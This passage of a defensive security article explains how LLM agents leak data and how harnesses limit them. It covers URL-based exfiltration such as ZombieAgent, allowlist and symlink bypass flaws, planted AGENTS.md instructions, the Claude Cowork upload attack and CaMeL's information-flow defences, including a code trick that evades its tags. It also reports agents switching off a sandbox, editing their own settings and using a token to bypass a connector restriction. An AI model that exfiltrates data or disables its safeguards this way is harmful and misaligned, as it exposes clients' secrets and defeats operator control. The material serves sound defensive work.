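The setting for user messages can stay at its default, which accepts addresses that appear in them. An attacker has less control over search results than over links on their own page, but the results don't come from a fixed set. The model writes the search query, and an attacker could plant text instructing it to search for a phrase that appears only on one of the attacker's pages. If the search engine has indexed that page, the search returns its address, and the model is then allowed to open it.

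### Addresses that a crawler has already seen

Under a rule OpenAI published in January 2026, the harness lets an agent open an address automatically only if OpenAI's crawler has already recorded that exact address, whether or not it has appeared in the conversation. The crawler is a program that explores public web pages and records the addresses it finds, without access to users' conversations or accounts. If it hasn't recorded the address, the harness either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

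OpenAI reasons that an address that was already public, independently of any conversation, is much less likely to contain a user's private data. This depends on the crawler not collecting addresses from conversations. If it did, an address containing the settlement figure could enter the index through the leak itself and then count as public.

Requiring an exact match also avoids the main weakness of trusting a domain. A trusted site may have a page that accepts any text in its query, but a newly composed query won't be in the index. The rule does cause warnings for legitimate addresses that a crawler can't find, such as a private link to a shared folder. Protection then depends on the user's answer, which may be unreliable, given that the Claude Code testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

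OpenAI describes the technical details in a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, an address that the user types into a message also counts as safe for that conversation. The blog's author had reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added a first check that December, but the author found ways around it, and the macOS and iOS apps initially lacked it. The author therefore sees a remaining risk that the check won't be used everywhere, since a new feature can fetch addresses without it.

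The ZombieAgent attack shows why the exact address matters. After an earlier attack, ShadowLeak, OpenAI had restricted how ChatGPT could alter addresses, but the restriction still allowed a single character at the end. According to the January 2026 news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ZombieAgent supplied one address for each letter and digit, plus a substitute for spaces, and had the agent open them in the order that spelled out the data. OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT open a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user provided it.

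That repair stops an attacker from using 36 new addresses, but the attacker can still use 36 that are already in the index. Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges this possibility. Anyone with a large enough website probably has that many indexed pages, and planted text can tell the model which page stands for which character.

### How much can a choice of address reveal?

Suppose an attacker can observe requests for N of the addresses that the assistant may open. When the model opens one, the attacker learns which of the N it was. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, and b such answers can distinguish 2^b possibilities. A choice among N addresses therefore carries at most log2 N bits. A series of k requests can take N^k different forms, so it carries at most k times as much:

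```
bits in k requests ≤ log2(N^k) = k × log2 N

N = 36, one request:      log2 36  ≈  5.2 bits
N = 36, five requests:    5 × 5.17 ≈ 26 bits
N = 36, nine requests:    9 × 5.17 ≈ 46.5 bits
```

This counts only the choice of addresses. The pauses between requests could carry a little more information. Making no request is also one extra possible message, which matters mainly when N is very small.

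A request can carry far more information if the model composes the address than if it chooses from a fixed list. Anthropic's tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If the model could fill 200 of them with letters and digits, a single request could carry about 1,034 bits, 200 times as much as a choice among 36 addresses. A rule against composed addresses is therefore very valuable, even though some information can still get out through the choice of address.

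Twenty-six bits are enough to identify one of about 60 million possibilities, but not a random 128-bit key, which would need 25 requests at this rate. If the opposing party expects the client's lowest acceptable settlement to be a multiple of £1,000 below £10 million, there are only about 10,000 possible answers, and three requests are enough to identify the right one. The opposing party can find out whether the client would accept less than £200,000 from a single request to one of two addresses.

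Spelling out words, as in Paul's attack, uses more requests than necessary. A nine-letter surname takes nine requests, but if the attacker has a numbered list of the thousand most common surnames, two requests can identify any of them. A cap on requests may therefore not be safe even if it is lower than the number of letters in most names. But the model has to carry out the more complicated scheme correctly. In the experiments of Lan and colleagues, at least one request reached the server in 99% of the single-request attacks and only 77% of those split across several requests.

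A cap limits the leak more predictably than an attempt to keep N small, because the number of bits grows in proportion to the requests but only slowly with the number of addresses:

| Addresses the attacker can observe | Bits per request | Bits in five requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 25.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 49.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 99.7 |

Embrace The Red suggests that an attacker could use thousands of addresses instead of 36. By this measure, increasing the number of addresses from 36 to 1,000 roughly doubles the amount of information leaked, as does increasing the number of requests from five to ten.

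Anthropic's max_uses parameter caps the number of fetches, but the tool has no cap by default. The cap applies to a single turn, meaning the work that follows one message from the user, so a conversation of ten turns with a cap of five still permits 50 fetches. With 36 addresses to choose from, 50 fetches can carry about 258 bits. Failed fetches count towards the cap, but if a turn continues over several API requests, fetches that the model made from code during an earlier request don't count. An office that wants a firm limit on the total would need to count fetches over the whole conversation.

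Embrace The Red also proposes caching pages for a few minutes or forbidding the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. With a cache, the harness returns a stored copy on the second visit, so the site's owner sees only the first visit. Both measures disrupt an attack that spells "Anna" with one address per letter, because the owner never sees the second "n".

They reduce the theoretical limit very little, however. With 36 addresses and no repeats, nine requests can still carry about 45 bits instead of 46.5, because the number of choices falls by only one each time:

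```
log2(36 × 35 × 34 × ... × 28) ≈ 45.0
```

The attacker can also publish a separate address for each character in each position. For nine characters, that takes 324 addresses, and the message stays readable even if the requests arrive out of order. If the number of requests is not capped, a ban on requesting the same address twice still limits how much information a session can carry. With 36 addresses, the limit is about 140 bits if the attacker sees the order of the requests, and 36 bits if the attacker sees only which addresses were requested. The limit rises with every address the attacker adds.

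A cache or a ban on repeats would have done little against Paul's site, because each page could generate links that nobody had opened before. Both help more when combined with OpenAI's rule, because an attacker then has to get each additional address into the crawler's index in advance.

All these figures depend on how many permitted addresses the attacker can observe, which may be far fewer than the assistant can open. A domain list can reduce that number to zero. If the law office permits only a few official sites with statutes and judgments, and the opposing party can't see their logs or place a redirect on them, that party learns nothing from which page the assistant opens. An office whose assistant needs the open web can't do this and would have to decide how many bits it is willing to leak.

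## How do limits held in code fail?

Paul's site got past a rule that Claude's fetch tool applied exactly as Anthropic had written it. Code can also fail to enforce a sound rule. The law office's allowlist works only if every route to a document goes through the check, names resolve correctly, and the model can't change the limit. Security researchers have documented failures of all three conditions in widely used products. An allowlist that meets all three can still expose too much if a permitted file contains more than the task needs.

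### Routes that avoid the check

In November 2026, the security company NordLayer described an employee who wanted an AI assistant to look something up in Confluence, a system for internal company documentation. The assistant's official MCP connection to Confluence appeared to block the pages. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, the employee asked whether creating an API token would give access another way, and the assistant confirmed that it worked.

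The employee suggested the workaround, although TechRadar's summary blames the agent for bypassing the restriction. Only the official connection enforced the limit. Confluence itself probably did not block the access, because an API token usually carries the rights of the person who creates it.

The same thing could happen in the law office if the assistant can run commands and the lawyer pastes a token for the archive into the conversation. The assistant could then reach the archive without the harness ever receiving a call to open_document. To prevent this, the office can stop users from creating their own tokens and have the archive refuse connections from the environment where the assistant runs commands. TechRadar also advises companies to provide approved routes. A lawyer who can get D-088 added to the list within minutes has less reason to try to bypass it.

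A limit can also fail because the program ignores it in one of its modes. Gemini CLI, Google's programming assistant for the command line, lets operators list the shell commands it may run, and has a mode called "yolo" that runs tools without asking the user. According to Google's advisory of April 2026, listed in a vulnerability database as OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), yolo mode ignored the list. An operator who had permitted only "echo", which prints text, had in effect permitted every command. Google recommended a strict list for workflows in which the assistant sorts issues that strangers submit to a software project, so the flaw affected the operators who most needed the limit. The advisory has a severity score of 10.0, the maximum.

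Elad Meged of the security company Novee, one of the people who reported the flaw, demonstrated it on Google's own repository. He used the settings that Google's documentation recommends for untrusted input, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. As a general fix, Meged proposes that a program repeat the check when it acts on a request, instead of relying on the result of an earlier check. Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI has applied the list in yolo mode too. Google warns that some workflows may now fail silently because they relied on commands outside their lists. Operators should find out which commands those were before they widen a list to fix a workflow.

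### Do file rules also bind shell commands?

Most programming assistants have one tool for opening files and another for running shell commands, and both can reach the same disk. According to a guide from the University of Vermont, a control on one of these tools in Claude Code doesn't automatically cover the other. Permission rules govern the file tools and determine whether a shell command may start. The operating-system sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start.

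Anthropic has extended the file rules to some shell commands. When a command redirects its output into a file, for instance, Claude Code checks that file as if the model had written to it directly. But a rule about shell commands matches only the text of the command. A rule that forbids commands beginning with "git push" doesn't match the same operation if an option comes between the two words. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold however the model words the command. The sandbox also has gaps, since operators can name commands that run outside it, and commands that can't run inside it are handled by the permission rules instead.

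Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, has permission profiles whose file rules apply to the shell commands it runs. In an example from OpenAI's *Permissions*, commands may write in a project folder but can't read files ending in .env, where programmers often keep passwords. However, if any configuration file that Codex loads still contains the older sandbox_mode setting, Codex uses its older sandbox settings instead of the profile, unless an administrator has centrally restricted the available profiles.

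A check can miss part of the program it is meant to limit. Forever Security, a company that monitors programming assistants, tested the browsers built into five of them. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Claude Desktop and VS Code confined a local web page to files in its project folder, but applied the check only to the page itself. The page could start a background script, called a web worker, that could read any file on the machine. Codex had no folder check. VS Code and Codex still had no fix on 29 October. The fix is to apply the limit to the whole process, so that it covers anything a page starts.

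### Names that lead to the wrong file

Suppose the office keeps its documents in ordinary folders, and the assistant may read only /data/matter. A programmer might check whether the requested path starts with that text:

```
allowed = "/data/matter"

/data/matter/D-102.txt            starts with allowed → open
/data/matter-private/D-300.txt    starts with allowed → open (wrong)
```

A check that accepts any path beginning with /data/matter also accepts /data/matter-private, which is a separate folder next to the permitted one. Letting badexample.com match example.com is the same kind of mistake, made at the other end of the name. To compare whole folder names, the code should accept only the permitted path itself and paths that begin with it followed by a slash. It must also resolve any ".." before comparing, because ".." means the folder above, and a path that begins inside /data/matter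 can use it to leave.

Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server, which gives a model access to folders that the user lists, made this comparison. Beber's *EscapeRoute* describes the flaw (CVE-2025-53110) and another involving symbolic links (CVE-2025-53109). He reported both to Anthropic on 30 March 2025, and the company released a patch on 1 July.

A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to another path. If /data/matter/notes is a link to D-300 in the private folder, its own path passes any comparison of text, and a program that opens it gets D-300. The check therefore has to find the link's target and compare the target's path with the list. Anthropic's server did this, but then reversed its own refusal:

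1. The server resolved the link, found that the target was outside the permitted folders, and raised an error.
2. A handler caught the error. The programmer had written it for new files, which don't exist yet and so have no real path to resolve.
3. The handler checked the folder that contained the link. The folder passed, so the server returned the link as a permitted path.

The law office's function can approve a request in only one place, but Anthropic's could return an approved path in two, and a refusal in one led to the other. The error handler should run only when the operating system reports that a file doesn't exist, and any other error should end in a refusal. Even then, writing to a link whose target doesn't exist yet can create a file outside the permitted folder, so the code should also refuse to write through links.

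In Beber's demonstration of the link flaw, the attacker had some access to the computer, as a local user with few rights who created the link, and Claude ran on behalf of a user with more rights. Reading a letter can't create a link, but some compressed archives can contain links, so the law office would be exposed if it unpacked files from the opposing party straight into the matter's folder. In one test, Claude commented that it had read a folder outside its permitted ones and that this might be a security vulnerability, but only after the server had opened the folder.

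OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists versions before 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01 as affected, while Beber gives 0.6.3 for the older numbering. Upgrading to 2025.7.1 or later makes this discrepancy irrelevant.

Someone could also swap D-102 for a link to D-300 between the check and the opening. In the code Beber examined, the checking function returned a path for another part of the server to use later, which left time for a swap. An attacker usually needs a program on the same machine to time the swap, so the risk is greater for an assistant that runs commands than for one that only opens documents. To guard against it, a program can check the file after opening it or have the operating system refuse to leave the permitted folder, as recent versions of Linux can.

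The office can avoid most of these errors by having the model request documents by identifier instead of by path. An identifier such as D-107 has no folder above it and can't be a link. The harness can look up the file's location in a table that the model can't change.

### Settings that the model can change

Programming assistants read instruction files in the folder where they work, such as AGENTS.md for Codex and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. In October 2026, Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a programming assistant on a customer's computer from installing a harmful package, and that its researchers had traced the instruction to a malicious AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. A website can save a file to that folder without a click or permission from the user.

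The researchers then opened Codex in a folder with the planted file and gave it an ordinary task. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that Codex first changed its own settings and then installed the package. According to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), Codex added the attacker's server to the configuration file for the whole computer, so later sessions loaded it whichever folder the user opened. Deleting AGENTS.md would not have removed the server.

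Forever also wrote a CLAUDE.md file to try a different attack on Claude Code. These were the results:

| Assistant | What the attack achieved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | It changed its settings and ran the attacker's code | Over 90% |
| Claude Code | It changed a setting so that its traffic, including the user's login token, went through the attacker's server | About 50% |
| Claude Code | It started a helper agent that let the attacker run code in the same session | About 20% |

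Most of the tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. Neither news report gives the number of attempts, so the margin of error is unknown. The rates also don't show how much safer one product is than the other, because the attacks had different aims and wording. The researchers did, however, find Claude much harder to fool. The AGENTS.md file was 13 kilobytes of dull engineering guidelines, and the researchers found that a short request to install a package was refused. Codex also follows such a file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there.

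The researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an assistant that obeys the instruction file in its folder is doing its job. This is a reasonable view of reading AGENTS.md, but it doesn't explain why the assistant could change its own settings, which code can prevent. OpenAI's built-in workspace profile lets commands write only to the project's folders and temporary folders, and keeps the project's .codex settings folder read-only by default. The file that Codex changed was in the user's home folder, so this profile should have blocked any command that tried to edit it. It's unclear from the news reports which permissions Codex had in the tests, or whether anyone approved the change. Claude Code normally asks before it writes to its .claude settings folder, but it has a mode that skips these prompts too.

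An assistant can also change its own settings without being told to. In Forever's test of the programming assistant Cursor, a web page contained a hidden command. The agent asked to run it, and the user approved with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, so the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page suggested this. Help Net Security notes that the attack depends on the model and doesn't work every time. Cursor released a patch on 1 October.

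Attackers can also supply the settings before the model reads anything. The security company Adversa AI studied four command-line assistants, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, that start helper programs defined in a project's own files. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes an attack in which one malicious file defines a helper and another tells the assistant to approve it. The user only has to answer yes, the default, when asked whether to trust the folder. This question doesn't appear when Claude Code runs unattended on a server. Gemini CLI used to trust folders automatically in unattended runs, which its April update also corrected. Attackers already use related methods. Google Cloud describes a malicious configuration file for Cursor, in a folder named "coding-challenge", that security scanners missed for several days.

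The settings that define a limit should therefore be kept somewhere that neither the project nor the assistant can write to. IT departments can set and lock Claude Code's rules centrally, and according to the University of Vermont's guide, users can't then permit what a central rule denies. Administrators of Codex can list the profiles that users may select, and Codex refuses all others, including any that OpenAI adds in later versions.

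In the law office, the list of documents, the session record and the harness's code should belong to a different account from the one that runs the assistant's commands. Otherwise the assistant could follow an instruction in the paragraph planted in D-102 and add D-300 to the list. The check would then approve D-300 even though it was working correctly.

### Permitted files that contain too much

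A correct allowlist would have permitted the file access in the other NordLayer case. A quality assurance engineer asked an AI programming assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for a GitLab access token, which it needed to reach the service that hosts the code. The file also contained production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service. TechRadar reports that the assistant read the whole file in each of 10 sessions over three weeks and sent its contents to an external AI service each time.

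An allowlist that included this file would have approved all ten reads, because it would have permitted the whole file even though the assistant needed only one line. TechRadar reports no misuse of the passwords, so the known harm is that they left the company. Replacing them all would still be sensible, and the assistant itself recommended this after a later mistake. It had opened a fresh copy of the project that lacked the configuration file, and instead retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which are named values that programs receive when they start. Some of these contained further passwords.

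A rule like OpenAI's, which denies access to .env files, might have stopped the first ten reads, but it would also have kept the assistant from the token it needed. It wouldn't normally cover environment variables, which a program receives without opening the file. Putting the GitLab token in a separate file would have kept the other passwords out of those ten sessions. It would be better for a tool in the harness to hold the token, send the request to GitLab, and return only the software changes, so that the assistant doesn't have to read the token. The harness can also start the assistant's commands with only the environment variables they need.

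The law office has the same problem if D-102 is a scan of a folder of correspondence that includes a letter about another client. The office can split the scan into separate documents or list individual pages in the allowlist. Smaller units take more work, though, because the list gets longer and the assistant has to ask for additions more often. The office could start by dividing only the few files that mix everyday material with something much more sensitive.

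### Tests for each fault

The office can test for these faults without writing an attack. It can create a dummy document that the model may not open, say D-999 for an invented client, and include a phrase that appears nowhere else. If that phrase turns up in a tool result, the limit has failed.

The tester should send most requests directly to the harness's code. If the requests go through the model, the model may decline to open D-999, and the test would then miss any flaw in the code's check. Each test also needs a request that should succeed, because a broken tool that refuses every request would otherwise appear secure.

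| Fault | What to try | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A route avoids the check | Request D-999 through every tool, including searches, shell commands and direct connections with the assistant's credentials. Repeat in every mode the office uses, including unattended runs. | The phrase appears in any result |
| A name leads to the wrong file | Request the paths listed below | The check approves a path outside the permitted folder |
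| The model can change the limit | From the assistant's account, try to edit the list, the settings, the session record and the harness. Then start a session in a folder with settings that loosen the limit. | An edit succeeds, or the looser settings take effect |
| A permitted file contains too much | Put a dummy password in a permitted file, beside something that a task needs, and run the task | The harness sends the dummy password to the model |

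For an assistant that may read and write in /data/matter, the path tests could include these:

```
read   /data/matter/D-102.txt                      open
read   /data/matter-private/D-999.txt              refuse
read   /data/matter/../matter-private/D-999.txt    refuse
read   /data/matter/link-to-D-999                  refuse
write  /data/matter/link-to-missing-file           refuse
write  /data/matter/new-note.txt                   open
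```

The missing file in the fifth line should be outside the permitted folder. The last line is a test for overcorrection. Deleting the Filesystem server's error handler would have repaired the server but also stopped it from creating new files.

Rules that use patterns, such as "no .env files", need extra test cases. On Linux and Windows, Codex can search for matching files before the sandbox starts, and a setting limits how many folders deep it looks. The search may miss a matching file in a deep subfolder or one created after the session begins, so testers should try both.

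None of these tests will reliably reveal a swap made after the check but before the file is opened, because the swap may have to happen within a fraction of a millisecond. A programmer can find this fault more easily by reading the code to see whether it opens the file before or after the check.

The office can also save a copy of the settings before a session and compare them afterwards. Forever similarly advises users to check their assistants' settings for servers and addresses they didn't add.

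The office should repeat the tests after every harness update, new tool or change of settings. Some workflows can also miss updates. Google's GitHub integration installs the latest Gemini CLI by default, but a workflow that specifies an older version still has the flaw in yolo mode. Meged found that patches can also help attackers. He reported several rounds of findings in Anthropic's GitHub integration, and he learned from each patch where to look next.

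He recommends that operators trace everything the assistant produces or can alter to any later stage that uses it with different privileges. Suppose the law office's assistant saves its summaries in the matter's folder, and a nightly program with access to the whole archive processes everything in that folder. A link the assistant saved there could lead the program to D-300 hours after the assistant's session ended.

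## What can injected text still achieve with documents the model may open?

Suppose the law office has fixed all these faults, and the assistant can open only D-101, D-102 and D-107. The paragraph planted in D-102 now contains an instruction to email D-101, including the client's lowest acceptable settlement, to an address outside the office, instead of a request for D-300. Both documents are on the list, and the lawyer uses send_email every day. If the model follows the instruction, no rule in the harness will block its calls.

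### A compiler with two sources of authority

The assistant is then a confused deputy, like Quarkslab's medical tool. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler (a program that translates source code) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in the system directory SYSX, so Tymshare had given it the right to write to files there. The billing records were in SYSX too. When one user named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had rights to SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

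Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse the billing file by name, but the SYSX directory held other sensitive files and would acquire more. It could refuse the whole directory, but some users had a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own rights and the user's, and then found that some programs needed more than two sets of rights.

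The compiler's right to SYSX was ambient authority, which applies to every request a program makes, whoever prompted it. Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not send the debugging output there. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also called *The Confused Deputy*, show a version for Unix-like systems, in which a launcher with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler.

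The law office could replace the send_email field that accepts any address with a capability that reaches only the lawyer. The assistant could then no longer email the outsider's address in D-102. But if the lawyer wants the assistant to answer the opposing party, it needs a capability for that address as well as one for D-101, and neither capability limits how the two are used together. Hardy's compiler did its two jobs in separate pieces of code, so a programmer could give each piece the right capability. A language model doesn't have this separation, because the lawyer's request and the planted one are in the same sequence of tokens.

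### Files that left through a permitted domain

In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an assistant that works on files in a folder the user connects. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor documented a way to steal those files, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. The attack used a document that looked like a "skill", a file of instructions for a type of task, but contained further instructions in white one-point type. When the user asked Cowork to apply the skill, Claude sent the largest file it could find to Anthropic's file upload service without needing anyone's approval. The request carried the attacker's API key, so the file arrived in the attacker's account.

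Cowork ran its commands in a virtual machine with restricted network access, but connections to Anthropic's domain were allowed. The model was also permitted to open the folder. Because the network rule checked the host but not the account, and anyone can open an account with Anthropic, injected text could direct the model to upload files from the folder to an attacker's account. A proxy could prevent this by accepting uploads only with the user's own key.

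The Decoder reports no fix for Cowork. Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, had earlier reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product. Anthropic acknowledged it but, according to PromptArmor, didn't fix it.

PromptArmor first used Claude Haiku and then succeeded with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test in which attackers adapted planted instructions to Opus 4.5 in programming tasks. The attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached 99% after a hundred. Some targets therefore evidently resisted repeated attacks, but an office can't tell in advance whether its own assistant would.

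### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a defence that Google DeepMind published in 2025. It assumes that planted text will deceive any model that reads it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of the system, describe how it works:

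1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees a document.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores the results in variables.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives that text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
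4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and its permitted readers. Values derived from others inherit their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. The policy examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

CaMeL calls the tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, which give their holder a right, the tags supply the facts needed to check a call against a policy.

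### The D-101 email in CaMeL

Suppose the lawyer asks for a summary of the letter by email. The planning model might write:

```
letter  = open_document("D-102")
summary = ask("Summarise this letter", letter)
send_email(to="lawyer@office.example", body=summary)
```

Only the quarantined model reads the planted paragraph. The paragraph can spoil the summary, but even without the tags it can't get D-101 opened, because no line of the program opens that document and the quarantined model can't add one.

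Now suppose she asks the assistant to compare the offer in D-102 with the notes in D-101, and to send the comparison to her barrister, whose address is in the letter:

```
letter     = open_document("D-102")
notes      = open_document("D-101")
comparison = ask("Compare the offer with our notes", letter, notes)
address    = ask("Find our barrister's email address", letter)
send_email(to=address, body=comparison)
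```

This program already contains every call the attacker needs. The planted paragraph only has to make the quarantined model return the outsider's address in the fourth line. The tags could look like this:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| letter | Opposing party | The office, the barrister, the client, the opposing party |
| notes | The office | The lawyer, the barrister, the client |
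| comparison | Both | The lawyer, the barrister, the client |
| address | Opposing party | Same as the letter |

The policy for send_email requires that the recipient be allowed to read the body. The outsider isn't, so the interpreter blocks the call. If the quarantined model returns the barrister's real address, the call goes through. A stricter policy could also require the address to come from a trusted source, but it would then block the legitimate email too, unless the lawyer confirmed the address.

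Separating the two models would not be enough without tagging the data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which planted text makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply, and the plan then sends the reply as intended.

CaMeL also doesn't have to treat everything the assistant writes after opening D-101 as confidential. The restrictions on D-101 don't apply to a meeting confirmation derived only from D-102, because the quarantined model had no access to D-101 when it wrote the confirmation.

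### What this protection costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. (Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give 67% for task completion, possibly from an earlier version of CaMeL's paper.)

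Independent tests suggest a higher cost when the policies are switched on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with their own agent, Randori:

| Agent and model | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks resisted, of completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
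| CaMeL, policies off, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |
| Randori, checks on, GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |

With only 16 tasks, the margin of error on the 37.5% is about 27 percentage points, but Nikolaou and colleagues found the same rate on the banking tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 6 of those 16 tasks and 49 of all 97 AgentDojo tasks. Some tasks failed because the plan wouldn't have worked under any policy. In 17 tasks, however, both CaMeL and the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues blocked the plan even though there was no attack.

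Most of the attacks fail even with the policies off. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairs of task and attack in the banking suite and found that in 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file read that the user's task would never put in the plan. Two of these attacks still succeeded because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a loop that could call whatever tool the file named. In the law office, a request to "do whatever D-102 requires" could have the same result.

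Randori completes most tasks with its checks on, partly because its plans may *endorse* a piece of untrusted data, declaring in advance that a tool may act on it. Without endorsement, task completion with the model Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75.0% to 62.5%. Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, Randori blocked that attack but could no longer pay genuine bills from a file.

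CaMeL checks its policies as the plan runs, so it may refuse the last step after completing several others. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues translates the plan into a model of its possible steps and checks this model before making any tool call. It could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in advance. The other six depend at least partly on facts known only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file. The extension can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring the assistant to request approval before it sends anything.

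### Where the tags lose track

A program can reveal D-101 without copying any of it. If it sends an email only when the client's minimum exceeds £200,000, then the email's arrival answers a yes-or-no question. CaMeL blocks the direct version, because the condition uses private data. Garby and colleagues found an indirect version that gets through, based on an example from the 1970s:

```
above = True
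tmp   = True
if minimum > 200000:  tmp = False
if tmp:               above = False
if above:             send_email(...)
```

If the minimum is higher than £200,000, the third line sets `tmp` to `False` and CaMeL tags it as private. The program then skips the assignment in the fourth line, so `above` stays `True` and CaMeL never tags it. The program sends the email. If the minimum is lower, the program sets `above` to `False` and sends nothing. In both cases, `above` contains the answer but has no private tag.

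An attacker who controls only D-102 can't write this program, and a planning model that reads only the lawyer's request is unlikely to write it. The gap matters more for the claim that CaMeL is safe whatever plan it runs. Garby and colleagues closed such gaps in their own language by tracking labels through every operation, and they checked their proof by machine. The proof doesn't cover a harmful choice of what to endorse.

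The tags can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of agents that each used CaMeL. A main agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. Instructions planted in the database couldn't change the first two agents' plans. But the main agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted. The notification agent then also emailed the data to an outsider.

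The repair by Peters-Gill and colleagues splits each request that one agent sends another into two fields. One contains instructions and can't include anything derived from a tool result. The other contains data, which never reaches the receiving agent's planning model. They tested the repair on an AgentDojo variant with several agents, in 949 runs under attack for each of five models. Average attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with the repair. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for most of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though they caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against it.

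On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The repair lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. All these tests ran with CaMeL's policies off, so the results show how well it protects the plan but not whether it would stop the email of the comparison from D-101.

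A long conversation creates a similar problem. The lawyer may read a summary of D-102 and then type "send that to the client". If the harness shows the planning model the summary to explain "that", the model also reads anything the planted paragraph added to the summary. *SPA* (2026) instead stores results as labelled objects that later plans can use without the planning model reading them.

The separation is harder to maintain when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, because the agent needs untrusted images to know where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and adds models to verify what is on the screen. Two attacks still got past these models, one with a fake cookie banner and one with altered pixels. Broader checks caught more attacks but also flagged more harmless pages.

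### False content and wrong labels

Suppose a forger sends the office a letter in the opposing party's name, giving a new bank account for the settlement payment, and the lawyer asks the assistant to prepare the payment it describes. The false account number is ordinary content in a permitted document, so the forger needs no hidden instruction or extra tool call. The successful attacks on Randori were of this kind, and Garby and colleagues note that they fall outside CaMeL's threat model.

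A policy could block every payment to an account number taken from a letter, but it would also block genuine payments. The tags can still help the lawyer if the assistant displays them. If she sees "Account number taken only from D-102", she has a good reason to telephone the other side before she pays.

Injected text can also do harm without any tool call, because people act on what they read. Tallam and Miller give the example of a PDF with a hidden line, styled as a system notice, that asks someone to forward the file to an outside address. The assistant may repeat the line in its summary, and a colleague may then forward the file. They propose scanning every answer for such lines, but this again depends on recognising bad text, which an attacker can reword.

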